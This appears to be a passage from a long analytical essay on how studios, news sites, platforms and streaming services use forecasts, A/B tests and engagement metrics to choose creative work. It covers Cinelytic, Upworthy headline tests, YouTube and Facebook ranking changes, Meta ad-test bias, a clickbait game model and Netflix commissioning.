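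Even the 5.1% may not be reliable. Viewers wrote the summaries after seeing the films, and may have written differently about films they enjoyed. Eliashberg and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it unlikely to matter much, because spoilers are mostly matter-of-fact. Yet two of the three most relevant predictors, the number of sentences in the summary and the percentage in the passive voice, depend on who wrote it. The test also relied on a single split of the data, so one or two big hits could change the result considerably.

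The same researchers later built a model closer to a real greenlighting decision. *Green-lighting Movie Scripts* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2010) used the actual shooting scripts and budgets of 200 films. It added measures such as the number of scenes and how evenly the characters shared the dialogue. It also replaced the single forecast with a range of possible revenues and their probabilities, so that a producer could weigh risk as well as expected return.

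They tested each method on films it had not learned from, holding out ten groups of 20 in turn. The new model did best, but only by a little. Its average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was equivalent to a factor of about 1.98, so a typical error on a $50 million forecast would mean actual takings of about $25 million or $100 million. A forecast from the budget alone was wrong by a factor of about 2.03. Their earlier method did slightly worse than both the budget forecast and the naive benchmark from the first paper.

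They also applied the model to two scripts that an independent company was planning to film. The more expensive one had a budget of $50 million and a median forecast of $54.3 million at the US box office, with a 90% range of $2.8 million to $182.9 million. With a 55% share of ticket sales, the company would need sales of about $91 million to recover its budget from US cinemas, so the range included both an almost total loss and a large profit.

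### Commercial forecasts

Companies were already selling such forecasts. The British firm Epagogix, founded in 2003, used a neural network to estimate how much a script would earn at the box office, and suggested changes to clients. According to The Irish Times' *Hollywood’s best friend at the box office just might be an algorithm*, unnamed studio executives told the writer Malcolm Gladwell that the firm's analysis could be eerily accurate. The company's head, Nick Meaney, conceded that it aimed at box-office success more than critical esteem and worked best for Hollywood films with American audiences. A studio that rewrites a script on such advice is using the forecast as a target, so Goodhart's law may apply.

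Vault, an Israeli company founded in 2015, offered to forecast a film's revenue from its screenplay or trailer (Huddleston, 2017, *A Computer Is Deciding What Movies You're Going to Watch Next*). Its chief executive, David Stiff, told Business Insider that its predictions were 65% to 70% accurate, and called this impressive because only 20% of films make their money back. But if Vault was predicting whether a film would make its money back, that low rate makes the task easier, because someone who predicts a loss for every film will be right 80% of the time. Stiff may have meant a harder task, such as predicting the amount of revenue, but then the 20% figure doesn't help us judge his claim.

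Software from Cinelytic, a Los Angeles company, relies less on the story and estimates revenue from the cast, genre, source material and release plan. A producer can swap one actor for another to see how the forecast changes in each country. *No, A.I. isn't deciding which movies to green-light* (Reilly, 2020) describes how co-founder Tobias Queisser demonstrated the software with four films released in 2019.

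| Film | Forecast, US ($m) | Actual, US ($m) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hellboy* | 23.2 | 21.9 | 6% |
| *What Men Want* | 56.0 | 54.6 | 3% |
| *Rocketman* | 91.7 | 96.4 | 5% |
| *Once Upon a Time in… Hollywood* | 126.1 | 142.5 | 12% |

These are impressive results, but the company chose the examples. Its forecast for *Joker* became far more accurate only after the film was made. Before the film was finished, Cinelytic expected it to open in 3,600 cinemas and take $130 million. After enthusiastic reports from the Toronto film festival, it assumed 4,300 cinemas and raised the forecast to $270 million. *Joker* took about $335 million in the US and Canada. The studio could not have had the second forecast when it decided whether to make the film.

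In January 2020 Warner Bros. signed a deal to use Cinelytic, and press reports differed on how the studio would use it. TVBEurope's *Warner Bros to use AI in greenlighting process* reported that the system would guide decisions at the greenlighting stage. In WVTF's radio interview *Warner Bros. Signs Deal With Artificial Intelligence Analytics Company* (2020), the technology reporter James Vincent said a source inside the studio had told him the system was mainly for marketing and distribution. Reilly identified the client as Warner's international division, which fits Vincent's account better.

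The two uses are hard to separate in practice, because an estimate of a film's earnings abroad helps both the person planning its release and the person deciding whether to fund it. None of these reports named a film that Warner approved or rejected because of the software. The deal therefore shows that a major studio was willing to pay for forecasts, but not that the forecasts changed what it made.

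In April 2026 Cinelytic announced a new model that forecasts revenue in 80 territories with "over 88% accuracy at the individual title level", according to Advanced Television's *The Cinelytic Group upgrades Cinelytic platform* (2026). The company said clients could use it from the earliest stages of development, but did not define accuracy. The figure could mean that forecasts miss by an average of 12%, which would be far better than the factor-of-two error in the 2010 study. It could also mean that 88% of films fall within the predicted revenue band, which is easy to achieve if the bands are wide.

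A forecast can be accurate in the second sense and still be of little use. If a forecaster predicts that each of the ten-film studio's films will take less than $50 million, the forecast is 90% accurate because it is right about nine of them. But it is wrong about the film that brings in $96 million, more than half of the studio's revenue.

It would also help to know which films Cinelytic used for the test, whether the model was trained on them, and how accurate a simple forecast from the budget would have been for the same films. It also matters whether the test used only information available when each project began. The inputs include the size of the release and whether the film plays in IMAX, which nobody knows for certain at that stage. If the test used the actual number of cinemas, its forecasts benefited from the judgement of distributors who had seen the finished film.

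### The scripts that nobody films

A forecast that only helps a distributor plan a release has little effect on variety, because the film already exists. When a studio uses a forecast to decide which films to make, the forecast also affects which films will be available to train the next model. Eliashberg and colleagues cite an estimate that writers register more than 15,000 screenplays a year with the Writers Guild of America. About 700 films a year are made in the United States, and forecasters cannot learn what the unmade screenplays would have earned.

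Eliashberg and colleagues recognised this problem in 2010 but argued that it was less serious than usual because studios had chosen scripts by intuition and the films' revenues varied widely. But wide variation among the films produced doesn't show that the rejected scripts were similar to the approved ones. The bias could also run in either direction. If executives approve an unusual script only when it is exceptionally good, the model will overestimate the revenue of unusual scripts in general. If they approve it but give it a small budget and few screens, the model will underestimate it.

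Studios are also likely to underestimate unfamiliar films by chance. Suppose a new kind of film has the same ten possible results as a studio's usual output, averaging $17 million, and the studio makes two. Of the 45 possible pairs of results, 34 average less than $17 million. The studio therefore has about a three in four chance of concluding that the new kind is worse, because the $17 million average depends on a hit that two films will probably not include.

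If the studio then stops making such films, it will never discover the mistake. A studio that overrates a kind of film tends to correct the error, because it makes more of them and sees the results. A cautious studio relying on experience or software can therefore permanently abandon good kinds of film, even if the audience's tastes stay the same. To avoid this, it would have to keep funding some projects with poor forecasts to learn from them, which is expensive when a single film can cost tens of millions of dollars.

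De Vany and Walls similarly thought that executives' attachment to past hits led to too many sequels and copies. A statistical model can strengthen this habit because it has more data to work from when a script resembles many earlier films. The Laboratorium's *The Formulaic* (2006) objected that such a formula might separate good westerns from mediocre ones but could never have invented the western. Inventing genres is the writer's job, so the more relevant worry is that the formula might have given the first western a low score because it had no precedents.

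Queisser argued that Cinelytic has the opposite effect. It uses only the last three to five years of results, so it leaves out older data from when studios gave women and minority film-makers fewer chances. Recent successes such as *Moonlight*, *Crazy Rich Asians* and *Parasite* then count in favour of similar projects. Vincent, speaking to WVTF, called machine learning "fundamentally conservative" because it repeats patterns in past data. They could both be right. After a success like *Crazy Rich Asians*, a model can favour similar films sooner than executives would have, but somebody first had to fund that film without a recent hit of its kind as evidence.

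Films could also become less varied if many studios bought the same forecasts. Several studios turned down *Star Wars* before Twentieth Century Fox made it, so the film exists because executives disagreed. Suppose each of five studios has an 80% chance of rejecting an unusual script. The chance that all five reject it is about 33% if they judge independently, but 80% if they all follow the same forecast. By 2020 Cinelytic's clients included Warner, Sony and STX, but they could combine its forecasts with their own judgement, so the real effect would be smaller than in this example.

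Film-makers in New Zealand resisted such advice. *AI at the greenlight* (Zalipour, 2026) describes how the team behind *Come Together*, a drama about a Syrian surgeon living as a refugee in Christchurch, submitted the script to the Swiss company Largo.ai. The company's reports classed the story as about 14% horror and 6% science fiction, although it contained neither. They also indicated that the first act was longer than usual. They suggested some actors of Pacific Island background for three New Zealand characters with white supremacist views, apparently because of the actors' build and appearance.

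Zalipour, who co-wrote the script, warned of "creative flattening", in which software reduces a story to features it shares with past successes. But the team already knew most of what the reports contained and changed nothing in the script, including its long first act. A team that needed money from an investor who trusted the reports might have found them harder to ignore.

Eliashberg and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method would make films formulaic. They replied that it identifies broad regularities within which writers can still be original, and cited research in which people produced more creative advertisements after learning a set of templates. Deborah Burnham, a poet and English lecturer, told The Pennsylvania Gazette that sonnets follow strict rules and that those rules served Shakespeare well. She also wondered whether writers would rule out possibilities once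 they believed a certain type of story would sell. Unlike the sonnet's rules, which allow any subject, a revenue model can lower a script's forecast because of its subject.

The best defence of forecasting is that it could find good scripts that human readers undervalue. Like models, readers learn from past hits, and they also have prejudices and bad days. A model that rated a script highly for reasons they had overlooked could get an unusual film made, and independent producers' interest in the Wharton work suggests some demand for such a tool. But studios had already approved all 81 films in the Wharton test. It showed that the model could improve on a set of films executives had chosen, but not whether it could find good scripts they had rejected. To test that, a studio would have to film scripts that its readers had turned down and the model had recommended, then compare the returns with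 those of its usual choices.

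## Testing headlines, thumbnails and ads on live audiences, 2010 to 2026

A news site can test alternatives far more cheaply than a film studio can, because another headline costs almost nothing to write. It can run one article under several headlines and compare them within hours.

Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters", tested headlines for every article on live audiences. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story before choosing the most promising ones to test, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 tests that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*.

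### One headline test

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces the results of a headline test for an article about gas fracking in New York. Upworthy's software randomly chose one of three headlines to show each visitor and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Because the choice was random, the three groups of visitors differed only by chance.

| Headline (paraphrased) | Times shown | Clicks | Click-through rate |
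|---|---|---|---|
| A last chance to save the water supply | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
| How to help in less than five minutes | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
| Why only Yoko Ono can stop the fracking | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |

The Yoko Ono headline beat the five-minute headline by 0.52 percentage points. To judge how much of that gap could be luck, a statistician calculates its standard error:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

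Here p is a headline's click-through rate and n is the number of times it appeared. The standard error is 0.27 points, so the 95% range for the true gap, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly zero to 1.05 points. The lead over the water-supply headline is more certain, with a range of about 0.2 to 1.2 points. Picking the best of three also selects partly for luck, as with the studio that picks the best of 100 forecasts, so the winner's future click-through rate will probably be below 1.24%.

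Upworthy's editors added to this problem by watching the results come in and stopping when they felt they had enough. Suppose two headlines are equally good and an editor checks the results ten times at regular intervals, stopping at the first difference that passes the usual 5% threshold. The chance of a false winner is then about 19%. Upworthy's dashboard showed a home-made score, whose formula kept changing, instead of a standard significance test. Such mistakes are common. Marketing professors Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte found that 57% of marketers analysed A/B tests incorrectly, a result they discussed in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics*.

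Even when a headline clearly wins, the editor still has to guess a lot. The Yoko Ono headline mentions a celebrity and a catastrophe, so the test can't show which of them attracted readers. Upworthy counted clicks but didn't measure whether people finished the article or felt cheated by it. The test ran on Upworthy's own pages, while many of its readers came from Facebook. Staff also believed the audience changed from day to day, because an article about a celebrity would briefly bring in many of that celebrity's fans.

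A short test also misses delayed losses. If a misleading headline makes readers less likely to click the following week, later articles get fewer clicks, but the headline's test results don't include that drop.

Another, more immediate drawback of testing is that about two-thirds of visitors to a three-way test see a losing headline. A bandit algorithm reduces that share by gradually sending more visitors to whichever headline is doing best. Yahoo News and The New York Times have both used such algorithms. Ye and colleagues asked whether language models could replace the test. The best model they tried in 2024 picked the winning headline only 47% of the time. But in simulations on Upworthy's data, a bandit that started from that model's predictions got 4% to 9% more clicks than ordinary A/B tests.

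### Negative words

Robertson and colleagues pooled Upworthy's tests to see whether negative wording attracts readers. They registered their hypotheses before seeing the main data. They kept the 12,448 of 22,743 tests that met their criteria, which together included 53,699 headlines, 205 million impressions and 2.8 million clicks. They used software to count the words in each headline that a standard dictionary lists as positive or negative, then compared headlines for the same story.

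In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average rate of 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared.

No editor could have learned this from a single test. A site would have to show each headline about two million times to detect such a small difference reliably, but Upworthy typically showed each one about 3,100 times. Small tests also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) ran large tests of whether rounded shapes on a web page attract more clicks, and found little or no effect.

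Matias (2024) reported that 22% of the Upworthy tests might not have been properly randomized. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a web cache had probably shown everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

The finding is therefore solid, but it is about how headlines were worded, not which stories Upworthy chose to cover. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. Longer headlines helped more than negative ones did, and a story's date mattered far more than either, with later stories getting many fewer clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers, but changes in the site's audience and page layout over those years may also have contributed to the decline.

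Many people would call these headlines clickbait, a word with no settled meaning. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) cites definitions based on how clickbait arises, what the writer intends, what effect it has and how readers perceive it. If clickbait means whatever gets the most clicks, it includes every test winner, even a plain newspaper headline that a definition based on sensational style would exclude. A platform that wants less clickbait therefore needs a measure other than clicks.

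### YouTube and Facebook change their targets

Other publishers soon copied Upworthy's headline style. In March 2015 its co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and in 2016 Facebook adjusted its ranking to show people fewer posts in that style. This change left the incentive to write such headlines in place. Twice in the same decade, a large platform changed the measure itself.

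YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. Some users, known as "reply girls", exploited this by posting responses to popular videos and using thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Many viewers clicked and quickly left. In March 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time instead. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%.

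Creators now had a reason to make longer videos. Animators complained that the ranking change hurt them, because a minute of animation takes far more work than a minute of someone talking over a video game. But YouTube also allowed ads in the middle of a video only if it was at least ten minutes long, a minimum it cut to eight in 2020. Many videos just over the minimum are probably that long because of the ad rule, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking change added to video length.

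Watch time is a flawed measure too, because people sometimes watch for an hour and regret it. YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and Goodrow described "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos rated four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. This brings the target closer to what audiences value, but for most viewing it is still a prediction based on behaviour. There is little public evidence of how creators responded. Watch time is much easier for them to aim for, because they can follow it minute by minute, while the survey score is calculated inside the company.

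In 2024, YouTube made widely available a tool that lets creators test up to three thumbnails on different viewers. It picks the winner by watch time, not clicks, so a thumbnail that attracts many people who leave immediately should lose.

Facebook announced in January 2018 that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. According to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, before adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Ten substantial comments, whether friendly or hostile, therefore earned a post 300 points, more than 250 likes did.

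According to the same documents, Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to produce more of them. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that it had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new ranking. In 2020 Facebook cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero.

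The people who made these statements had something to gain from blaming Facebook, and nobody compared them with similar publishers that the change did not affect. Politics may have become angrier for other reasons. Still, the party said how it had changed its own output and why, which is more direct evidence than a rise in angry posts would be. Creators may have supplied something different after each platform's change, but neither case shows that people's preferences shifted.

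### Why an ad test can pick the worse ad

Advertisers run enormous numbers of tests on these platforms. Upworthy randomly chose which headline each visitor saw, but an advertising platform randomly chooses only which ad each person is eligible to see. Its targeting system then selects, from those eligible, the people it expects to respond. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains how this problem, known as divergent delivery, can make a better ad look worse.

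In their example, an advertiser compares a Words ad with a Numbers ad. The audience contains "Poets" and "Quants", and the platform can tell them apart but the advertiser cannot. An ad's effect, or lift, is the extra response it produces compared with showing no ad.

| | Lift among Poets | Lift among Quants | Quants' share of those targeted | Average lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
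| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The Words ad works better on both groups, yet the Numbers ad appears to win by 24 to 20 because Quants respond more strongly to any ad and the platform shows the Numbers ad mostly to them. If both ads had reached the same mix, with 57% Quants, the Words ad would have won by 23 to 20. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The advertiser can't detect it because the platform reports only the averages.

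Braun and Schwartz became interested in the problem while helping the city of Detroit recruit staff in 2018. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. Women made up 52.2% of the people who received ads for a domestic violence officer, 47.4% of those who received ads for a patrol officer, and 57.0% of those who received a control ad about school attendance. These gender differences are modest, but Facebook also targets people using many characteristics that it doesn't report, and differences in those would not be visible.

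*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) used data that outsiders can't get to compare the audiences within each of 181,890 A/B tests. Three of the five researchers work full-time for Meta, which owns Facebook, and a fourth works there part-time. The comparison covered 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user for ad ranking. About 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful imbalance. In 3,204 "lift tests", which compare people eligible for an ad with people from whom Meta withholds it, only 0.16% were that large.

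Lift tests are a sound way to measure whether one ad works, but not to compare two ads, because each ad's lift is measured among the people Meta selected for it.

Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser who will run the winning ad on Meta with the same targeting wants to know how the ad and the targeting perform together. That defence is fair for such an advertiser, but it doesn't help one like Detroit, which wanted to use the results for posters and job fairs, where no algorithm would choose who saw them. Academic researchers have made the same mistake often enough that Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) wrote guidance on how to report such studies, in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*.

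Burtch and colleagues found that advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving both ads identical settings, including where they appear. But almost nobody does this. Only three tests in the sample met the researchers' strictest conditions, and the researchers had to search two years of records to find 17 more. Many advertisers are therefore probably judging images and slogans by results that partly reflect who saw each ad. If they then make more ads in the winning style, the platform's targeting influences which ads get made as well as who sees them.

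### Short-term response and long-term effect

Even a perfectly balanced test can mislead if it ends too soon. In Market Leader (2013), the marketing specialists Les Binet and Peter Field warned that a campaign's effects in its first six months are a poor guide to its eventual success. Price promotions raise sales quickly, but the increase soon fades. Advertising that makes people feel warmly towards a brand works slowly, but it can raise sales for years and let the company charge more.

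In slides for *The long and the short of it*, Binet and Field compared emotional campaigns with rational ones, which mainly convey information. Their evidence came from 996 campaigns for 700 brands in a database kept by the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), the trade body for British advertising agencies.

| Length of campaign | Emotional campaigns reporting very large profit gains | Rational campaigns reporting very large profit gains |
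|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 10% |
| 2 years | 30% | 20% |
| 3 years or more | 43% | 23% |

Among campaigns that had won creative awards, 24% reported very large direct effects, compared with 34% of other campaigns. A manager who judged ads by these immediate responses would therefore tend to reject the more creative ones.

The slides also compare campaigns that companies tested on audiences before launch with campaigns they didn't. Pretested campaigns were 10 percentage points more likely to have very large reported sales effects if they lasted up to six months, but 10 points less likely if they lasted two years or more. This is the closest the data come to a test of predicted engagement, and it suggests that pretesting selects for quick results. But companies may also pretest the campaigns they are least sure about.

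Binet and Field recommended spending about 60% of a budget on building the brand and 40% on prompting immediate sales. According to the IPA's *The next chapter for ‘The Long and The Short of It’*, their 2018 figures were 62% and 38%. In a paid feature in The Irish Times (2023), Field stressed that the split was only an average. He put the brand-building share at about 80% for financial services and 40% for charities.

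The most serious objection to the research is that its data came from entries for the IPA's effectiveness awards. Agencies chose which campaigns to submit and wrote the accounts of how well they had done. *£6bn of other people’s money*, an article from the large advertising group WPP that praises the research, calls the database a library of "provenly effective" campaigns. The database therefore includes very few failures, and is unlikely to include an emotional campaign that wasted three years of spending.

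Selection of this kind can make short-term and long-term success seem to conflict when they don't. Suppose half of 100 campaigns succeed in the short term and half in the long term, with no connection between the two. Then 25 succeed in both, 25 only in the short term, 25 only in the long term, and 25 in neither. Agencies submit the 75 that succeeded in at least one. Among those, only half of the short-term successes also succeed in the long term, while all of the short-term failures do. A researcher who saw only the entries would conclude that short-term success reduces the chance of long-term success.

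Other differences between campaigns could explain the results. Large, established brands can afford years of emotional television advertising, and might have made more money anyway. Companies also tend to continue campaigns that are working, so a campaign's length may be partly a result of its success. The IPA's members earn their living from creative campaigns, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion.

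Later work has also weakened the idea of a strict trade-off between immediate sales and long-term growth. *Brand-building ads boost short-term sales, and now you can prove it*, a MiniMBA article by a self-described fan of the research, reports that brand advertising produces both, while ads aimed at immediate sales have little lasting benefit. Some effects plausibly take longer than six months to appear, which makes a two-week test of clicks a poor basis for choosing a campaign. The evidence for a particular ratio of brand to short-term advertising, or for emotional advertising as the cause of higher profits, is much weaker. Stronger evidence would come from randomly assigning regions to different kinds of campaign and following their sales for several years.

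### A game between creators

A headline test compares works that already exist, so it can't show how ranking changes like those at YouTube and Facebook affect what creators make next. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies this effect with a mathematical game in which creators can put effort into quality or into gaming tricks, both of which raise engagement.

Each creator makes one item, choosing its quality q and its level of tricks g. A viewer then arrives, and the platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those the viewer would accept. In the simplest version,

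engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1

value to the viewer = q − g/t + α

The number γ is the cost of a unit of tricks relative to a unit of quality. Viewers with a higher t tolerate tricks better. The value of an item made with no effort is α, and a viewer accepts an item if its value is at least zero. The recommended creator earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but all pay their costs.

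Suppose there are two creators and all viewers are alike, with t = 1 and α = 0. Viewers then accept an item only if its quality, q, is at least equal to its tricks, g. A creator whose quality exceeds its tricks could replace a little quality with the same amount of tricks, which would keep engagement the same and lower the cost, because tricks are cheaper. Each creator therefore keeps substituting until q = g, when viewers are just willing to watch. An item of quality q then costs (1 + γ)q.

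The creators still have to decide how much effort to put in. If one always chose the same amount, the other could win by doing slightly more. They would keep outdoing each other until the prize was no longer worth the effort. One of them would then do better to make no effort, and the other could win with very little. The only stable outcome is for both to vary their effort unpredictably.

Let F(q) be the probability that the rival's quality is below q. A creator who chooses q can expect to earn

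F(q) − (1 + γ)q

Creators will vary their effort only among choices that earn the same on average. A creator who makes no effort has no costs and wins nothing, so each of these choices must earn zero on average. This means F(q) = (1 + γ)q, so quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). The viewer sees the better of the two items, and its quality averages two-thirds of that maximum.

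| Cost of tricks, γ | Average quality viewed | Average tricks viewed | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The first surprising result is that making tricks more expensive lowers average quality. Viewers won't accept tricks without quality to compensate for them, so creators have to supply both. When tricks cost more, the combination does too, and creators competing for the same prize make less of both.

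Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming them easier. But the higher quality doesn't make viewers better off in this example, because the additional tricks cancel it out. If an item made with no effort is worth something to viewers, say α = 0.5, easier tricks leave viewers slightly worse off. Making tricks easier by lowering γ from 0.5 to 0 more than doubles average quality, from 0.28 to 0.67, but reduces the average value to viewers from about 0.01 to zero.

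Surprisingly, viewers can also do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking. If the platform picks at random from acceptable items, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so neither creator makes any. With α = 0.5, viewers then get a value of 0.5. If the platform instead ranks by engagement and tricks take no effort, average quality rises from 0 to 0.67, but average tricks rise to 1.17, leaving viewers with a value of 0. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse for viewers than random choice when viewers are alike and α is above zero. With two types of viewer, either method can be better.

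Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can't happen if viewers are alike, but it can if they differ enough in how well they tolerate tricks. When they differ that much, each creator aims at one group and puts in little effort, because a small group offers a small reward. In one example with ten groups, the average quality viewed is at most 0.1, compared with 0.67 when the platform ranks by quality. Variety also falls. With ten sufficiently different groups, two creators and tricks that take no effort, creators design items for only the seven least tolerant groups, and the other three see items made for those seven.

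A platform can't observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest it could approximate a quality ranking by surveying a sample of viewers, much as YouTube does.

These results depend heavily on viewers knowing what an item is worth before they watch it, which forces creators to match tricks with quality. Clickbait usually works because people can't tell in advance, and a creator who can fool viewers doesn't need to add quality. Immorlica and colleagues handle this case by assuming that disappointed viewers leave the platform, which is more plausible over several months than over a single click. Creators in the game can increase both tricks and quality, but the documentary maker had a fixed ten weeks to split between substance and hooks, and a commissioner who never walked away, so more hooks meant a worse film.

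The game also assumes that the platform knows how much each viewer tolerates tricks, and that all creators have the same costs and gain the same amount from every recommendation. A journalist with a reputation to protect might behave differently from an anonymous account.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for evidence that quality and tricks go together, using survey data from an audit of Twitter's ranking in which 1,730 people assessed tweets from their feeds. They used the apparent anger of a tweet's author as a measure of tricks and the tweet's number of "favourites" as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is poor support for the theory, because favourites are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than others.

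Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), the platform has only a noisy estimate of each viewer's tastes, so it can recommend the wrong item even when nobody uses tricks. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) leaves out tricks and compares always recommending the best item with choosing at random from all but the worst. The second rule still gives creators a reason to avoid coming last, unlike the fully random choice that removed all effort from the earlier game. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the platform divides attention among creators and sets the number of ads to maximize its advertising income. Viewers can leave if the content isn't worth the time they spend on it and the ads, so the platform has a financial reason to keep quality just high enough that they stay.

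## Viewing data and the commissioning of series and films, 2011 to 2026

Most creators on YouTube and Facebook pay for their own work and then see how the platform ranks it. A subscription streaming service pays for many of its series and films, and it records what each member watches, pauses and abandons. In March 2011 Netflix, which had built its business on other companies' films and programmes, ordered its first big original series, the political drama *House of Cards*. According to MediaCommons' *The Big Data TV*, Netflix committed $100 million to 26 episodes without seeing a pilot, the trial episode that American networks traditionally filmed before ordering a series.

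According to *Big data* (Peng, 2013), Netflix ordered *House of Cards* mainly because its members liked the director David Fincher, the actor Kevin Spacey and the British version of the story. A New York Times report quoted by The Next Web (2016) added that a "healthy share" of members had watched Fincher's work from beginning to end. Joris Evers, a Netflix spokesman, called the series "a calculated bet" (Treu, 2014, *While you watch Netflix, Netflix watches you*). Netflix also used the same viewing data to promote the series, showing Spacey's fans trailers that featured him.

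This forecast was much simpler than those of the box-office models, and it concerned a project that producers were already offering to several networks with Fincher and Spacey attached. Deadline reported at the time that Netflix had outbid HBO and AMC, which wanted the series without having such viewing records. The data may therefore have persuaded Netflix to pay more or to do without a pilot, but Netflix did not get the idea for the series from them. They also contained no information about whether the scripts would be good.

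When the second season was released in February 2014, 16% of members watched at least one episode within 24 hours, according to Forbes figures that Treu cites. The bet succeeded, but one success is weak evidence that the method works. Testing it properly would require a list of the other projects that had equally promising figures, including the ones that failed.

Netflix also changed how it described its decision-making. Van Es (2023), in *Netflix & Big Data*, argues that the company encouraged a "myth of big data" that its systems were all-knowing, then presented itself as relying on both "data" and "gut" as public criticism of algorithms grew. Ted Sarandos, then in charge of programming, said in 2015 that decisions were 70% data and 30% judgement. Van Es notes that in 2018 he said they were 70% gut. His position may have changed less than these figures suggest, because he had added in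 2015 that the 30% needed to be on top. The proportions are also hard to measure when an executive studies the figures and then follows a hunch.

The pseudonymous analyst The Entertainment Strategy Guy argues in *The Algorithm is a Lie* (2022) that no algorithm picks Netflix's shows. In *Over 50 Examples of Writers Complaining about an "Algorithm" That Doesn't Exist* (2023), he wrote that people make these decisions and that Netflix cancels shows that don't get good ratings. This is a useful correction to the more excited accounts of *House of Cards*. But an executive who cancels a series because too few people watched it is still managing by engagement, so the choice of measure matters just as much as it would if an algorithm made the decision.

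### How two series can swap places

A streaming service can count how many people start a series, how many finish it and how many hours they watch. In 2019 Netflix told a UK parliamentary committee that it counted "completers", households that had watched at least 90% of a film or season. Netflix also divides a title's cost by a measure of its viewing that gives more weight to new subscribers, according to a press report that Boykis quotes in the newsletter Normcore Tech. The extra weight makes sense if the title is the reason they joined.

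These measures can rank shows differently. Suppose a service must choose between renewing a thriller and a period drama, each with a first season of eight one-hour episodes.

| | Thriller | Period drama |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the season | $60m | $30m |
| Members who started it | 16m | 4.8m |
| Members who finished it | 6.4m (40%) | 3.6m (75%) |
| Hours viewed | 80m | 32m |
| Views (hours viewed ÷ 8) | 10m | 4m |
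| Cost per view | $6.00 | $7.50 |
| Members who would otherwise have cancelled | 320,000 | 240,000 |
| Cost per member kept | $188 | $125 |

The thriller has more views and a lower cost per view. The drama has a better completion rate and costs less for each member it keeps, perhaps because its fans find little else on the service that they like. If each member who stays is worth another $150 in fees, the thriller brings in $48 million, which is $12 million less than it cost, and the drama brings in $36 million, which is $6 million more than it cost. A service that judged them by cost per view would renew the thriller, even though it lost money and the drama made money.

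A streaming service can see which members stayed, but not which of them would have left if a series had not existed, so any figure for what a series is worth in retained members is an estimate. The best-known estimate comes from internal documents, obtained by Bloomberg in 2021, in which Netflix valued the Korean series *Squid Game* at $891 million, about 42 times its cost of $21.4 million.

Guy Aridor, a marketing professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, and five co-authors at Netflix have worked on a related estimate. Netflix can't vary the price of a single title, but it randomly varies parts of the home page for some members. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), the researchers used this variation to model what people watch when a title is harder to find, and whether they watch anything at all.

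The result is a title's incremental viewing, the hours that Netflix would lose without it. If viewers would have spent 70 million of the thriller's 80 million hours on other Netflix titles, its incremental viewing is only 10 million hours. If the drama's fans would have spent 17 million of their 32 million hours on other Netflix titles, the drama adds 15 million hours, more than the thriller.

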